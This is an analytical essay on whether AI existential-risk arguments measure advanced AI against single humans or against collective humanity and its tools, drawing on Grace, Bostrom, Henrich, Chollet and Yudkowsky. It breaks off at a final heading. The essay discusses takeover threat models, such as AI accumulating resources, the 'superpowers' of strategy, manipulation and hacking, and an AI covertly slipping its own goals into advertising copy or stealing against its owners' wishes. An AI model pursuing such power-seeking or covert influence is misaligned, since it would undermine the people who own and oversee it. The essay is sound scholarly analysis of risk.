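# Comparing advanced AI with collective humanity and its tools rather than with individual humans

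## The step in the AI risk argument that compares machines with people

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future away from people. Arguments for taking this possibility seriously usually claim that AI systems may become more intelligent than humans and would then be able to overpower them. "More intelligent than humans" can mean that a machine outperforms any single person at intellectual work, or that it outperforms all people together, including their companies, governments, markets, stored knowledge and software. The second standard is much higher, so a machine could meet the first without coming close to it. For example, no engineer could build an airliner alone, and a machine somewhat better than the best engineer probably could not either.

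Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), written for the research group AI Impacts, makes the fullest case that arguments about AI risk shift from one meaning to the other ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The essay covers more than this, but it is a good place to start because Grace first sets out the argument she means to criticise.

### The argument in three parts

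Grace says that she based her outline on "countless conversations in the AI risk community, and various reading". It is therefore a composite, and no particular author has to answer for every step. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to have goals that it pursues.
2. If it does, the outcome it wants will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe.
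3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they could take control of it from people.

Grace uses "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Many writers on AI risk have something far more capable in mind, and much of the disagreement comes from this difference.

The first claim is about agents, which are systems that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal. A tool, by contrast, is software that does cognitive work on request while a person decides what to do with it. Grace lists three reasons to expect agents: they are economically useful, machine learning may produce them even when developers do not intend it, and, according to "coherence arguments", a system with somewhat inconsistent aims has reason to make them more consistent and so become more strongly goal-directed. She adds that a tool might do almost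 the same cognitive work as an agent. An agent saves its owner from having to look at the objective and work out what to ask for.

The argument for expecting AI systems to have bad goals is that safe goals are hard to specify, and that it is hard to make a trained system adopt the goal its developers chose. Goals that look harmless can also conflict, because almost any ambitious goal gives an agent a reason to gather resources. Grace illustrates this with one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two are rivals if either project could fail for lack of energy.

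None of this shows that people would lose, since an agent with terrible goals but little power could do only local harm. The third claim has to show that they would, and Grace outlines two ways it could happen. In the fast scenario, AI destroys humanity through extraordinary skill at technology and strategy, perhaps after a cycle of self-improvement, or perhaps because ideas destructive enough to do this are only slightly beyond human reach. In the slow scenario, AI systems accumulate money, influence and other resources until they control the future.

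Both routes depend on a comparison of abilities, and the wording of the slow one shows how easily that comparison shifts. In the outline, power would be more available to AI systems "than to humans on average" because the AI has "far greater intelligence". But the average human is an individual, and it is humanity that would have to lose control. "Far greater" is also a much higher bar than the "somewhat more capable" of Grace's definition. The argument starts with a machine slightly better than the best person, but its conclusion requires a machine or group of machines that can beat everyone.

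### Two baselines and three kinds of superintelligence

Terms for distinguishing the two comparisons existed well before Grace wrote. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom graphed machine intelligence rising over time and used horizontal lines to mark levels of ability. One line, the human baseline, marks the intellectual ability of a representative adult with the information sources and technology available in developed countries. A higher line, the civilization baseline, marks the combined intellectual ability of all humanity.

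*Superintelligence 6*, notes from a 2014 online reading group on the book, lists four points on the curve in order. Machine intelligence first passes human level. It then reaches "crossover", after which most of the system's further improvement comes from its own actions rather than from people's work on it. Next, a single AI system becomes as capable as all of human civilization, and after that it reaches "strong superintelligence".

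Bostrom's lower line, the human baseline, already includes technology, since it describes an ordinary person with a computer and an internet connection. Grace's superhuman AI, which only has to slightly exceed the most capable human, would be above that line but might be far below the civilization baseline. Sebastian Benthall's critique of Bostrom, *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), argues that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that can be quantified, so the vertical axis has no unit and the gap between the lines has no known size.

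What carries a machine from one line to the other is a simple model of growth, which Benthall writes as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving it, and *R* is "recalcitrance", how hard it is to make the system smarter by adding effort. Most of *O* comes from people before crossover and from the system afterward. If *O* then rises in proportion to *I* while *R* stays fixed, intelligence grows exponentially, and if *R* falls, it grows even faster.

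Bostrom classified possible transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence by their length. A slow "takeoff" lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. The speed affects how much the choice between the two baselines matters in practice. If a machine makes the transition in an afternoon, it makes little difference that it was briefly weaker than civilization. If the transition takes thirty years, there are machines better than any person but weaker than people together for all that time, and anyone making the argument has to explain what happens in that period. A recent review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), notes that rapid gains might happen inside laboratories while the wider economy barely changes. Most people would then know little about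 these gains, so humanity's combined ability would be of limited use in responding to them.

Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot.

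The standard of comparison differs between forms of superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's glossary entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares that form with "a typical human mind", so a system could qualify by outpacing one person. A collective superintelligence has to outperform existing cognitive systems of every kind. Benthall points out that Bostrom counts governments as potential intelligent systems, so this form would have to outdo the organisations that people already have.

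### Whether the literature compared AI with one person

Grace objects that the basic argument "claims (or assumes)" that the mental capacity of an individual human is the relevant bar, so that a machine that passes it will outcompete humans in general, if it does not destroy them outright. She connects this claim with a common opening in introductions to AI risk, which attributes human dominance over other species to intelligence. Her criticism is fair to some of the literature, but not to its best-known book.

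Many definitions of superintelligence compare machines with individual humans. In 1997 Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a wording that TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala still quote in the AI Alignment Forum's entry on the term. In effect, this sets the bar at the best single brain. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an expert survey posted in 2025 but carried out long before, used a similar bar. It asked how soon after broadly human-level AI there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. A machine could surpass every individual human and still be less capable than a large company, so these figures are not estimates of when AI might reach the civilization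 baseline, although readers could easily take them that way.

It is fine to define a system by comparison with individuals, but a mistake to infer from that definition that the system is a match for the species. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay that shares its title with the later book, is a nearly pure example of this mistake. It defines superintelligence as a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". A page later, Bostrom argues that once people had built one they could leave all further inventing to it, because a superintelligence is by definition "much better at inventing than we are". If "we" means all the world's inventors working with one another's results, this does not follow from the definition, although the word "vastly" lends it some support. The same essay discusses peer review, scientific journals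 and the patent system as ways to raise collective intelligence, so Bostrom plainly knew that human ability depends partly on organisation, but he left this out of the definition.

An earlier passage has the same looseness. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that soon after machines match people, "humans will be unable to compete intellectually with artificial minds". Toby Walsh, a computer scientist sceptical of runaway machine intelligence, quotes this in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He asks which level of human intelligence a machine would have to exceed before runaway growth began, and whether it might be that of the smartest human ever, so he too compares the machine with an individual.

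Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is harder to classify. Its examples of human control over the environment are Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine, all the work of enormous organisations. It then says that human cognition, "even in groups, and with the assistance of technology", depends centrally on the brain, an organ with tight limits on its size, energy, signalling speed and memory. This begins to answer Grace, because if groups and their tools all depend on brains, a system free of those limits might outperform groups too. But it leaves open how far groups can escape those limits, for example by storing more in a library than one brain can remember.

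The charge mostly fails against Bostrom's 2014 book. The book has a separate line for civilization and treats networks and organisations as one possible path to superintelligence. *SRG 4*, another of the reading group's summaries, records that Bostrom considered the internet as a whole a contender. The book also lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom counts such a skill as super only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. He uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a technological lead big enough for complete world domination, which requires more than a lead over a single rival.

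The book's argument also covers machines far more capable than the best person. Miles Brundage's *superintelligence review* reports that Bostrom, following the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. Another review, on the website Fourmilab, suggests that a mature superintelligence might be as far beyond one human, "or all humanity combined", as humans are beyond brewer's yeast. If the gap is that large, it hardly matters whether the machine is compared with one person or with all of humanity.

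The criticism applies to anyone who argues that a somewhat superhuman AI could overpower humanity without improving further, and to introductions that leave the baseline unclear. It doesn't apply to an author who accepts civilization as the baseline and argues that machines will reach it quickly. A critic of Bostrom's book therefore has to dispute its case for a fast takeoff. Grace does this too, under a separate heading, where she points out that feedback loops can run at very different speeds and that a confident conclusion of doom needs evidence of a fast one.

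### Two objections, and what Grace concludes from them

Grace's criticism of the third claim contains two separate objections. The first is that human power is collective. Most of what people can do depends on a society that stores discoveries, coordinates large numbers of workers and grants its members affordances, such as being allowed to own property, sign contracts, be paid or hold office. A machine that surpasses one person does not necessarily surpass that society. The second objection is that humans have tools, so an AI agent should be compared with people using the best non-agentic software of their time. As that software improves, the agent must be more capable to surpass them.

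One can accept either objection and reject the other. Even if organisation adds little and a few brilliant people account for nearly all progress, a scientist with excellent software might keep pace with an AI agent. Even if tools always trail far behind agents, millions of cooperating people might be more powerful than one machine. The objections also need different replies. A large population of AI systems would be something like a society itself, which helps answer the objection about collective power. It does less to show that an agent can do important things that a person with equivalent software cannot.

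Neither objection implies that humanity is sure to win. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, an anonymous catalogue of sceptical positions, includes the much stronger view that no number of AI copies or variants could be smarter than all humanity combined. It also cites a British poll of people who put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI below 1%, in which 34% said they did not believe AI would be able to defeat humanity and 35% said it would not want to. Grace, by contrast, guesses that AI systems will easily outdo people at absorbing humanity's stock of information and at coordinating with one another, which would make them at least as likely to win as the simpler argument implies.

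The two objections give her reasons to expect that AI of around human ability will not destroy the world immediately or gather power as readily as one might imagine, though more powerful systems might take it in the long run. She describes her points as gaps in an argument, which someone may already have filled in writings she has not read. She concludes that enough of the uncertainties might turn out dangerously to make existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", but she does not see how anyone would come to think such a catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

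## Whether human power comes from individual intelligence or accumulated culture

The objection that human power is collective depends on how people came to dominate other species. They may have done it by being clever as individuals, or by building on one another's discoveries.

Bostrom put the case for cleverness briefly in his 2009 essay. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans dominate the Earth because of their brains, not their muscles or teeth.
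2. Those brains produced the social organisation and the accumulated technology and science that civilization rests on. Every invention had to pass through a human mind, so brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilization develops.
3. Brain power is not fixed, and machines could in principle process information better than nervous systems do.
4. A machine that vastly outperformed the best human brains could therefore develop new technologies quickly, and the future might depend on what it was built to want.

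Oxford University Press, summarising Bostrom's 2014 book, says that if machine brains come to surpass human brains as human brains surpass those of other animals, machines could become as powerful relative to people as people are to animals.

Bostrom credits brains with creating culture, but billions of brains created it over thousands of years. His conclusion about a machine follows only if a single mind's ability is a good guide to what the species achieved.

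Grace thinks individual intelligence is a poor guide to power. She imagines Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can get drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. Alice is cleverer, so individual intelligence cannot explain why Bob is so much better off. Grace attributes the difference to discoveries that people made and passed on in the meantime, and to better coordination. For Alice, large-scale coordination might mean several tribes meeting occasionally to trade, whereas Bob has banks and instant messaging. A machine with human-level intelligence and nothing else would be in Alice's position.

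Grace also doubts that intelligence brings enormous advantages among people who share the same stock of knowledge. She cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 can expect to earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. That is a useful advantage, but much smaller than the gap between Alice and Bob.

Alice and Bob have similar brains, so the example shows how much society matters when brains stay roughly constant. It can't show what would happen if brains changed a lot, which is what Bostrom's argument is about.

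### The evidence that culture accumulates

Grace named *The Secret of Our Success*, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, as the standard reference for her view, though she had not read it. Henrich studies cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that build up over generations until no one could have invented them alone.

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that a society works somewhat like a brain whose neurons are people. New ideas arise from the connections between people and do not require a genius, just as a thought does not require one particular neuron. Many inventions come from luck, from combining existing ideas, or from small improvements. At least 22 people made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same two authors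 and travelling among islands. That they had the same idea at about the same time is less surprising if they were working from the same materials than if the idea depended on an exceptional mind. In the London School of Economics press release *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), Muthukrishna says that an innovator does better to be social than smart.

These are selected examples, and Muthukrishna and Henrich say that nobody has analysed a random sample of inventions. Individual ability also played some part in each. Charles Goodyear discovered vulcanised rubber when he accidentally brought rubber into contact with a hot stove, but he had to recognise what he was looking at, which he could do partly because a rubber company had already made him aware of the industry's problems. *Not by transmission alone*, a review of research on invention, also treats individual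 thinking as a necessary link between the pressures on a group and what it invents.

Comparisons between populations are more systematic. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite a study of Pacific islands which found that islands with more people and more outside contact had more tools, and more complex ones. They also cite evidence that larger cities produce more new patents per person. The finding about cities is harder to interpret, because inventive people may move to large cities.

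### Tasmania's lost tools

If accumulated knowledge depends on a society, it might be lost when that society shrinks or loses contact with others, even if its members remain as intelligent as before. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that this happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes. The archaeological record suggests that the Tasmanian toolkit was once larger. At Rocky Cape, the ratio of stone to bone tools rose from 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago to 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago, and bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

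Henrich's explanation is a model in which *N* people each try to copy the most skilled member of their group. Copying is imperfect, so a learner typically falls short of the expert by an amount α. Results also vary, with a spread β, and a few learners surpass the expert through luck or experiment. The next generation then copies the best of them. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

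$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(\varepsilon + \ln N)$$

where ε is a constant, about 0.577. The group loses α through poor copying, and the other term is what it gains from having somebody exceptional to copy. Larger groups are more likely to contain such a person. Skill increases only if *N* is above a threshold:

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - \varepsilon}$$

Suppose a skill is hard to learn, with α eight times as large as β. The threshold is then about 1,670 people, so a group of 4,000 would keep improving while a group of 1,000 would slowly lose the skill. For an easier skill, with α only five times β, 83 people are enough. This could explain why the Tasmanians lost complex tools while their stone tools improved slightly.

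Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up fishing and warm clothing because these were not worth the effort in their climate. Henrich replies by comparing them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived somewhere at least as cold and hunted similar animals. The Fuegians had bows, nets, sewn clothing and bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps to make. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they had kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

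Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) criticise the model in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They say there is no good evidence that ancient people generally copied the most skilled person available, and many studies of small societies find that children learn mainly from their parents. In simulations, population size made no difference when learners copied only a parent or adopted the most common behaviour. Henrich had allowed for some parental teaching, and his formula gives slower change but the same threshold if people copy the most skilled person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise. The two results are compatible, because population size stops mattering in his formula only when *p* is zero. Researchers still dispute how often people learned from someone outside the family, and whom they chose when they did.

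Vaesen and colleagues also point out that a group whose skills are declining could practise or trade more before it abandoned a tool. They object that Henrich defines a complex tool as one that is hard to copy, when other definitions are available. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size mattered much less under a definition taken from the social scientist Herbert Simon, based on how much a tool's parts depend on one another. Other critics, according to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, have pointed to small populations that maintained highly complex technologies.

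Tests of the effect have given mixed results. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. Mark Collard, who led that study, later co-wrote the critique of Henrich. In an experiment described in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after learning from one, two or four others. Of these groups, only those who learned from one person made planes that flew further over successive generations, and they improved about as much as people who worked alone. Seeing more planes may have overloaded the other groups' memories. Three earlier sets of experiments, which Muthukrishna and Henrich cite, found the opposite for sufficiently complex tasks.

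Population size may therefore be a poor explanation for what happened in Tasmania. But Grace's argument requires only that people inherit far more than they could work out for themselves, which these critics do not dispute.

### Why other apes have no science

A stronger objection to the cultural account is that other apes also live in societies and learn from one another. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes a group of chimpanzees that arrived at a new use of tools by combining what several of them had tried, which others then learned by watching. Yet no group of chimpanzees has developed anything like science, so something about individual human brains must make accumulation possible. In the opening chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom credits "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization" with allowing humans to think abstractly,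 communicate complex thoughts and accumulate information across generations far better than any other species. If small changes in brains had such large effects, another small change might too.

Muthukrishna and Henrich accept much of this. They note that human brains are 3.5 times the size of chimpanzee brains. In their simulation of how brains evolve, cumulative culture appears only under narrow conditions, including very accurate copying, and is more likely if the species' ancestors were already good at learning by themselves. So neither side thinks that living in a society is enough, but they disagree about what the human brain adds.

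In the best-known experiment on this question, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, who had not yet learned to read or gone to school. On physical tasks, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a suitable tool, the children and chimpanzees both succeeded about 68% of the time and the orangutans 59%. On social tasks, such as following someone's gaze or copying a demonstrated way of getting something out of a tube, the children succeeded about 74% of the time and the apes only about a third. This suggests that early in life humans are much better than other apes at learning from others, but no better than chimpanzees at reasoning about objects.

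The comparison was somewhat uneven because the experimenters were human, so the apes had to read the behaviour of another species. Toddlers are also far from adult ability. Adults understand the physical world far better than chimpanzees do, but they have also had many years of culture, so it is hard to say how much of that understanding comes from their brains. Apes even beat adults on some tests. Collins (2016), in his review *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, mentions that trained chimpanzees are often better at recalling the order of digits flashed briefly on a screen, though he disputes the idea that humans have no advantage in raw brain power.

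If early humans stood out mainly because they could learn from one another, a machine that was merely better than people at solving problems alone might not repeat the leap from ape to human. Grace similarly argues that the relevant differences between humans and other primates may be ones that help with communication, and that even if there was an especially powerful change in how brains work, AI researchers might not find it at the same stage of development. Crossing the threshold into cumulative culture may also have been a single event, after which better brains bring only ordinary gains. Nobody knows whether another such threshold exists above human ability. But this argument gives little reassurance about a machine that is much better than people at learning from others, because that ability gave humans their lead.

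### Chollet's version, and Yudkowsky's reply

Five years before Grace, François Chollet, the creator of the deep learning library Keras, made a similar argument against the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. He thought most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and science. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Chollet thought an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body today, would probably achieve no more than a smart contemporary, because otherwise people with exceptionally high IQs would already have extraordinary control over the world. He also argued that a superhuman AI could not build a better one by itself, because building superhuman AI takes a civilization.

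In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky repeatedly asks why Chollet's arguments would not also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, who also depend on their bodies, surroundings and companions. He also argues that the limits of what human geniuses achieve reveal little about a machine with 100 times the size or 10,000 times the speed of a human brain, because all humans, including Einstein, have nearly the same brain.

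Grace later questioned whether the range of human ability is so narrow. On the Elo scale, which rates chess players, the best and worst humans are about 2,000 points apart, while amateurs are perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above random play. AI went from amateur level in the 1950s to world champion level in 1997. This is fairly weak evidence, because her figure for random play comes from guesses on an internet forum and chess may not be typical. But it does show that the range of human ability can be large compared with the gap between amateurs and random play.

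Yudkowsky's best evidence comes from the board game Go. Human skill at Go is a good example of cumulative culture, because future masters learn as children from stronger players and from a vast record of past games. AlphaGo began by learning from that record. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, and within three days of playing against itself it was far better than any human. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a more general system couldn't overtake human science in the same way.

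AlphaGo Zero proves that a machine can sometimes do without centuries of accumulated knowledge. But a Go program can play as many games as needed inside a computer, and the rules determine who won, whereas someone studying a disease has to wait to see whether patients recover. Yudkowsky replies to such arguments that needing some experience does not mean needing a lot of it, or needing thirty years instead of three days. He is right, but how much experience a machine would need is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies widely between fields.

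He also disputes what Chollet infers from feral children, who grow up without human contact and do not develop normal human abilities. Children have always grown up around other people, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could develop without them. Human brains' need for culture therefore doesn't show that every possible mind needs it.

Yudkowsky and Chollet disagree less about bottlenecks than it first appears. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster but who still have to do experiments on computers, and suggests that progress might be 50 times faster. He accepts that much of the extra thinking would be wasted, but the acceleration would still be huge. He also sees no reason to insist on an "individual" intelligence, since a hundred agents that behaved coherently would have the same effects as one. This is a reasonable answer to Chollet, although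 it abandons the simple comparison between one clever mind and humanity.

### What an AI system could inherit

AI systems train on a large share of what people have written, so they start with much of the knowledge that Bob had and Alice lacked. How close this brings them to Bob's position depends on what people have not written down.

Part of the missing knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to state it fully. With the Fuegian arrows, for example, Henrich says that the fine details of straightening gnarled wood and attaching feathers are hard to work out, and that small errors greatly affect how the arrow performs. Someone watching an expert sees only the behaviour and has to reconstruct the skill behind it, and a reader of a written description would have even less to go on. People may also fail to notice what they have left out when describing a skill. According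 to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, most people have at best a partial understanding of how the things around them work, and don't realise it.

Other knowledge is built into objects. Grace gives the example of a factory, whose owner benefits from the intellectual work of the people who built it. The owner may not have access to that work in explicit form, and someone reading the internet is even less likely to. An AI system that could use a factory could benefit in the same way. Grace expects that AI systems could learn from customs, people and objects much as humans do, given the same opportunities.

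Grace guesses that AI systems will outdo people at absorbing what humanity knows, and there are plausible reasons to think so. Yudkowsky notes that every newborn human starts learning from nothing, whereas machines can copy knowledge directly. In Henrich's terms, a copied system would lose nothing in transmission, so α would be zero. Grace acknowledges that if her guess is right, the mistake about individual intelligence might make little difference to the outcome.

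What society allowed the systems to do would still matter. A system without legal rights might have difficulty trading, taking part in politics or building up wealth.

Grace's economic argument starts from the idea that most of what a person has comes from society, and that their own work buys them only a small share of what society produces. Someone twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of the same technology, not technology that is twice as good. A moderately superhuman AI system would be in much the same situation, so it would normally sell its work to other people instead of keeping a private store of inventions. Few households try to build a rival technological civilization, and Grace sees no more reason for such a system to try.

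If so, Grace argues, the main way for an AI system to gain power would be through its earnings. But it would probably earn nothing, because it would not need to be paid to work and its human owners would keep the proceeds. Its work might make those owners very powerful without giving the system any power. She allows that a system could still gain some influence. One that writes advertisements, for example, could slip in material that slightly advanced its own goals while still doing its job.

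This is a good reason to doubt that AI systems would gradually become rich and influential just by being useful. It is less persuasive about systems that act against their owners' wishes. Ownership keeps power away from a system only if the owner can control what it does, and a system that can steal money or persuade someone to act for it does not need its own bank account. Yudkowsky also describes a more extreme case, a system that can design its own biological machinery and so no longer needs most of what the human economy produces. Such a system would not need wages or rights, but it would have to be far more capable than the somewhat superhuman AI Grace has in mind.

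## How a group's ability depends on the kind of task

For comparing a machine with a whole society, there is no single measure of what the society can do, because the advantage of having more people varies enormously from task to task. Ten people can carry about ten times as many bricks as one person, but they may do no better than one on a riddle that none of them can solve alone. Ten hikers who have to stay together walk at the speed of the slowest.

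The psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks this way in his 1972 book *Group Process and Productivity*, and social psychology teachers still use his scheme. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong uses a tug of war as an example of an additive task, because the team's expected pull is the sum of its members' efforts. Course notes from the University of Oregon explain how the group's result should relate to its members' abilities on the other kinds of task.

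| Kind of task | What sets the group's result | Everyday example | Effect of adding an ordinary member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum of all contributions | A tug of war | Always some gain |
| Best-member (Steiner's "disjunctive") | The ablest member | Solving a riddle | Usually none |
| Weakest-member ("conjunctive") | The least able member | Hiking as a group | None, or a loss |
| Averaging ("compensatory") | The average of all judgements | Guessing the weight of an ox | A smaller random error |

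These statements describe what a group could achieve, but Steiner held that actual productivity equals potential productivity minus "process losses", which come from poor coordination or from members not trying as hard. For example, in rope-pulling experiments that the French engineer Max Ringelmann published in 1913, people in groups of eight each pulled only about half as hard as they did alone.

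On a best-member task, the main danger is that the group ignores the right person, since the Oregon notes point out that a group can match its best member only if it recognises who that is. Another set of notes, the University of Oregon's *Group Problem Solving*, lists some informal rules that groups follow. Under "truth wins", the group adopts a correct answer as soon as one member proposes it. Under "truth-supported wins", another member has to back it first. A group is more likely to follow the first rule when an answer is easy to check, as with many riddles. Advice about how to win a war is much harder to check, so a society may contain the person with the best strategy and still follow someone else.

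Averaging has a different limit. If each person's guess has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average of *N* guesses is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

When people's errors are independent (correlation ρ = 0), averaging a hundred people's estimates reduces the error to a tenth of one person's. But if ρ is only 0.1, averaging cannot get the error below about 32% of one person's, however large the crowd, because errors from a shared misconception do not cancel out.

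### When only the best person counts

Grace recognises in a footnote that her objection is weaker for best-member tasks. She imagines ranking mathematical problems by difficulty. Several people can solve problems at level 9, but nobody can solve one at level 10, so human society as a whole can't either. The first AI system to solve a level-10 problem would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it would surpass all people combined at this task.

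This is correct if the problem cannot be divided, but many hard problems can be, especially if people have time to build on earlier results. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years working largely alone on Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than three centuries. But he relied on Ken Ribet's earlier proof that proving part of another conjecture would be enough to settle it, and he needed Richard Taylor's help to repair a gap in his argument. A level-10 problem for any one person may be several level-9 problems for a profession. Grace's footnote therefore applies best to a single insight that nobody can reach in stages.

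A larger population is also more likely to contain somebody exceptional, and Henrich's explanation of the lost Tasmanian tools depended on this. As an illustration, suppose that ability at some task follows a normal distribution. The best of 100,000 people would then be, on average, about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 8 billion, roughly today's world population, would be about 6.4 above it. On the IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, these would be scores of about 166 and 196, a difference of only 30 points for a population 80,000 times as large.

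Doubling the world's population would raise the expected ability of the best person by only about 0.1 standard deviations. Raising it by one standard deviation would take more than a thousand times as many people. On these assumptions, searching for more talent would not let humanity match a machine slightly better than the best living person.

There are good reasons to doubt the assumptions. IQ scores follow a bell curve because test designers scale them that way, and nobody has measured ability at the one-in-8-billion level. Achievement often looks much more unequal than a bell curve would predict. For instance, a few scientists publish far more papers than most. If ability had a "heavy tail" like this, population would matter more. Under one standard heavy-tailed distribution, a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, doubling the number of people makes the best of them about 41% better,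 however many there were to begin with. A different objection makes the effect of population smaller. Most of the 8 billion never get the training to attempt the task, so the pool of candidates for most kinds of work is a tiny part of humanity.

It is also doubtful that ability can be measured on a single scale. The best number theorist is unlikely to be the best diplomat or virologist, and humanity can use a different expert for each task. Even if a group did only as well as its best member on every important task, an AI system that had to outperform humanity on all of them would need to beat thousands of specialists, each in their own field. That is harder than being somewhat more capable than any one of them, though much easier than doing all the work of 8 billion people.

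### When people divide the work

Grace's main example of collective work is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, whom she calls "mythically smart", worked on it. She thinks some individuals may have saved the project a great deal of labour, but that these were more likely the people running it than the scientists. She says that expecting something slightly smarter than a person to produce better weapons than such a project would be "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

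That factor assumes that the hundred-thousandth worker adds as much as the first. Large groups usually suffer a parallelisation penalty, because people duplicate one another's work, wait for one another and spend time in meetings. A simple way to represent this is to say that *N* workers produce as much as *N*<sup>λ</sup> workers would if there were no penalty. As another illustration, this is what 100,000 workers would be worth:

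| λ | Equivalent number of workers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 |
| 0.75 | about 5,600 |
| 0.5 | about 316 |

If λ is 0.5, a machine could match the whole project by doing the work of 316 people rather than 100,000. That is still far beyond "somewhat smarter than a person", but the lower requirement matters a great deal for a single mind that runs much faster than a human one.

Economists who study growth have tried to measure λ for research. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

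$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

Here *A* is the level of productivity, *I* is the amount of research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as productivity rises. The exponent λ describes the returns to adding effort at one moment. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress.

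It is hard to isolate λ in historical data. When research effort and productivity both grow at steady rates, the ratio of those rates gives only λ/β. A low λ (a severe parallelisation penalty) can therefore produce the same long-run growth as a high β (ideas quickly getting harder to find). Economists call the penalty the "stepping-on-toes effect". *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020), a statistical review of the literature, reports that published results vary so much that the size of the effect is difficult to assess.

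*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects estimates of a closely related exponent, ranging from 0.10 to 0.56. One study of international data found 0.21. Several studies of American patents found values between 0.12 and 0.34, and another found 0.56. If these numbers applied to the Manhattan Project, its 100,000 workers would have been equivalent to between 3 and 630 people.

The bottom of that range can't be right, since no three people could have built an atomic bomb in a few years. The estimates mostly come from equations that predict patents, which are a crude measure of discoveries. Some also measure the effect of adding researchers without adding equipment, which should make the returns look worse than if the whole laboratory expanded. The estimates also describe fairly modest changes in research effort, so they are a poor guide to going from one worker to 100,000. *N*<sup>λ</sup>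 doesn't account for the fact that a lone worker has to master every specialism and do every step in order.

The exponents describe research, but much of the Manhattan Project was building and running enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium. That work probably suffers a smaller penalty than the search for ideas. So Grace's factor of a hundred thousand is probably too high for the scientific part of the project but may be more accurate for the construction.

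### One champion against a crowd

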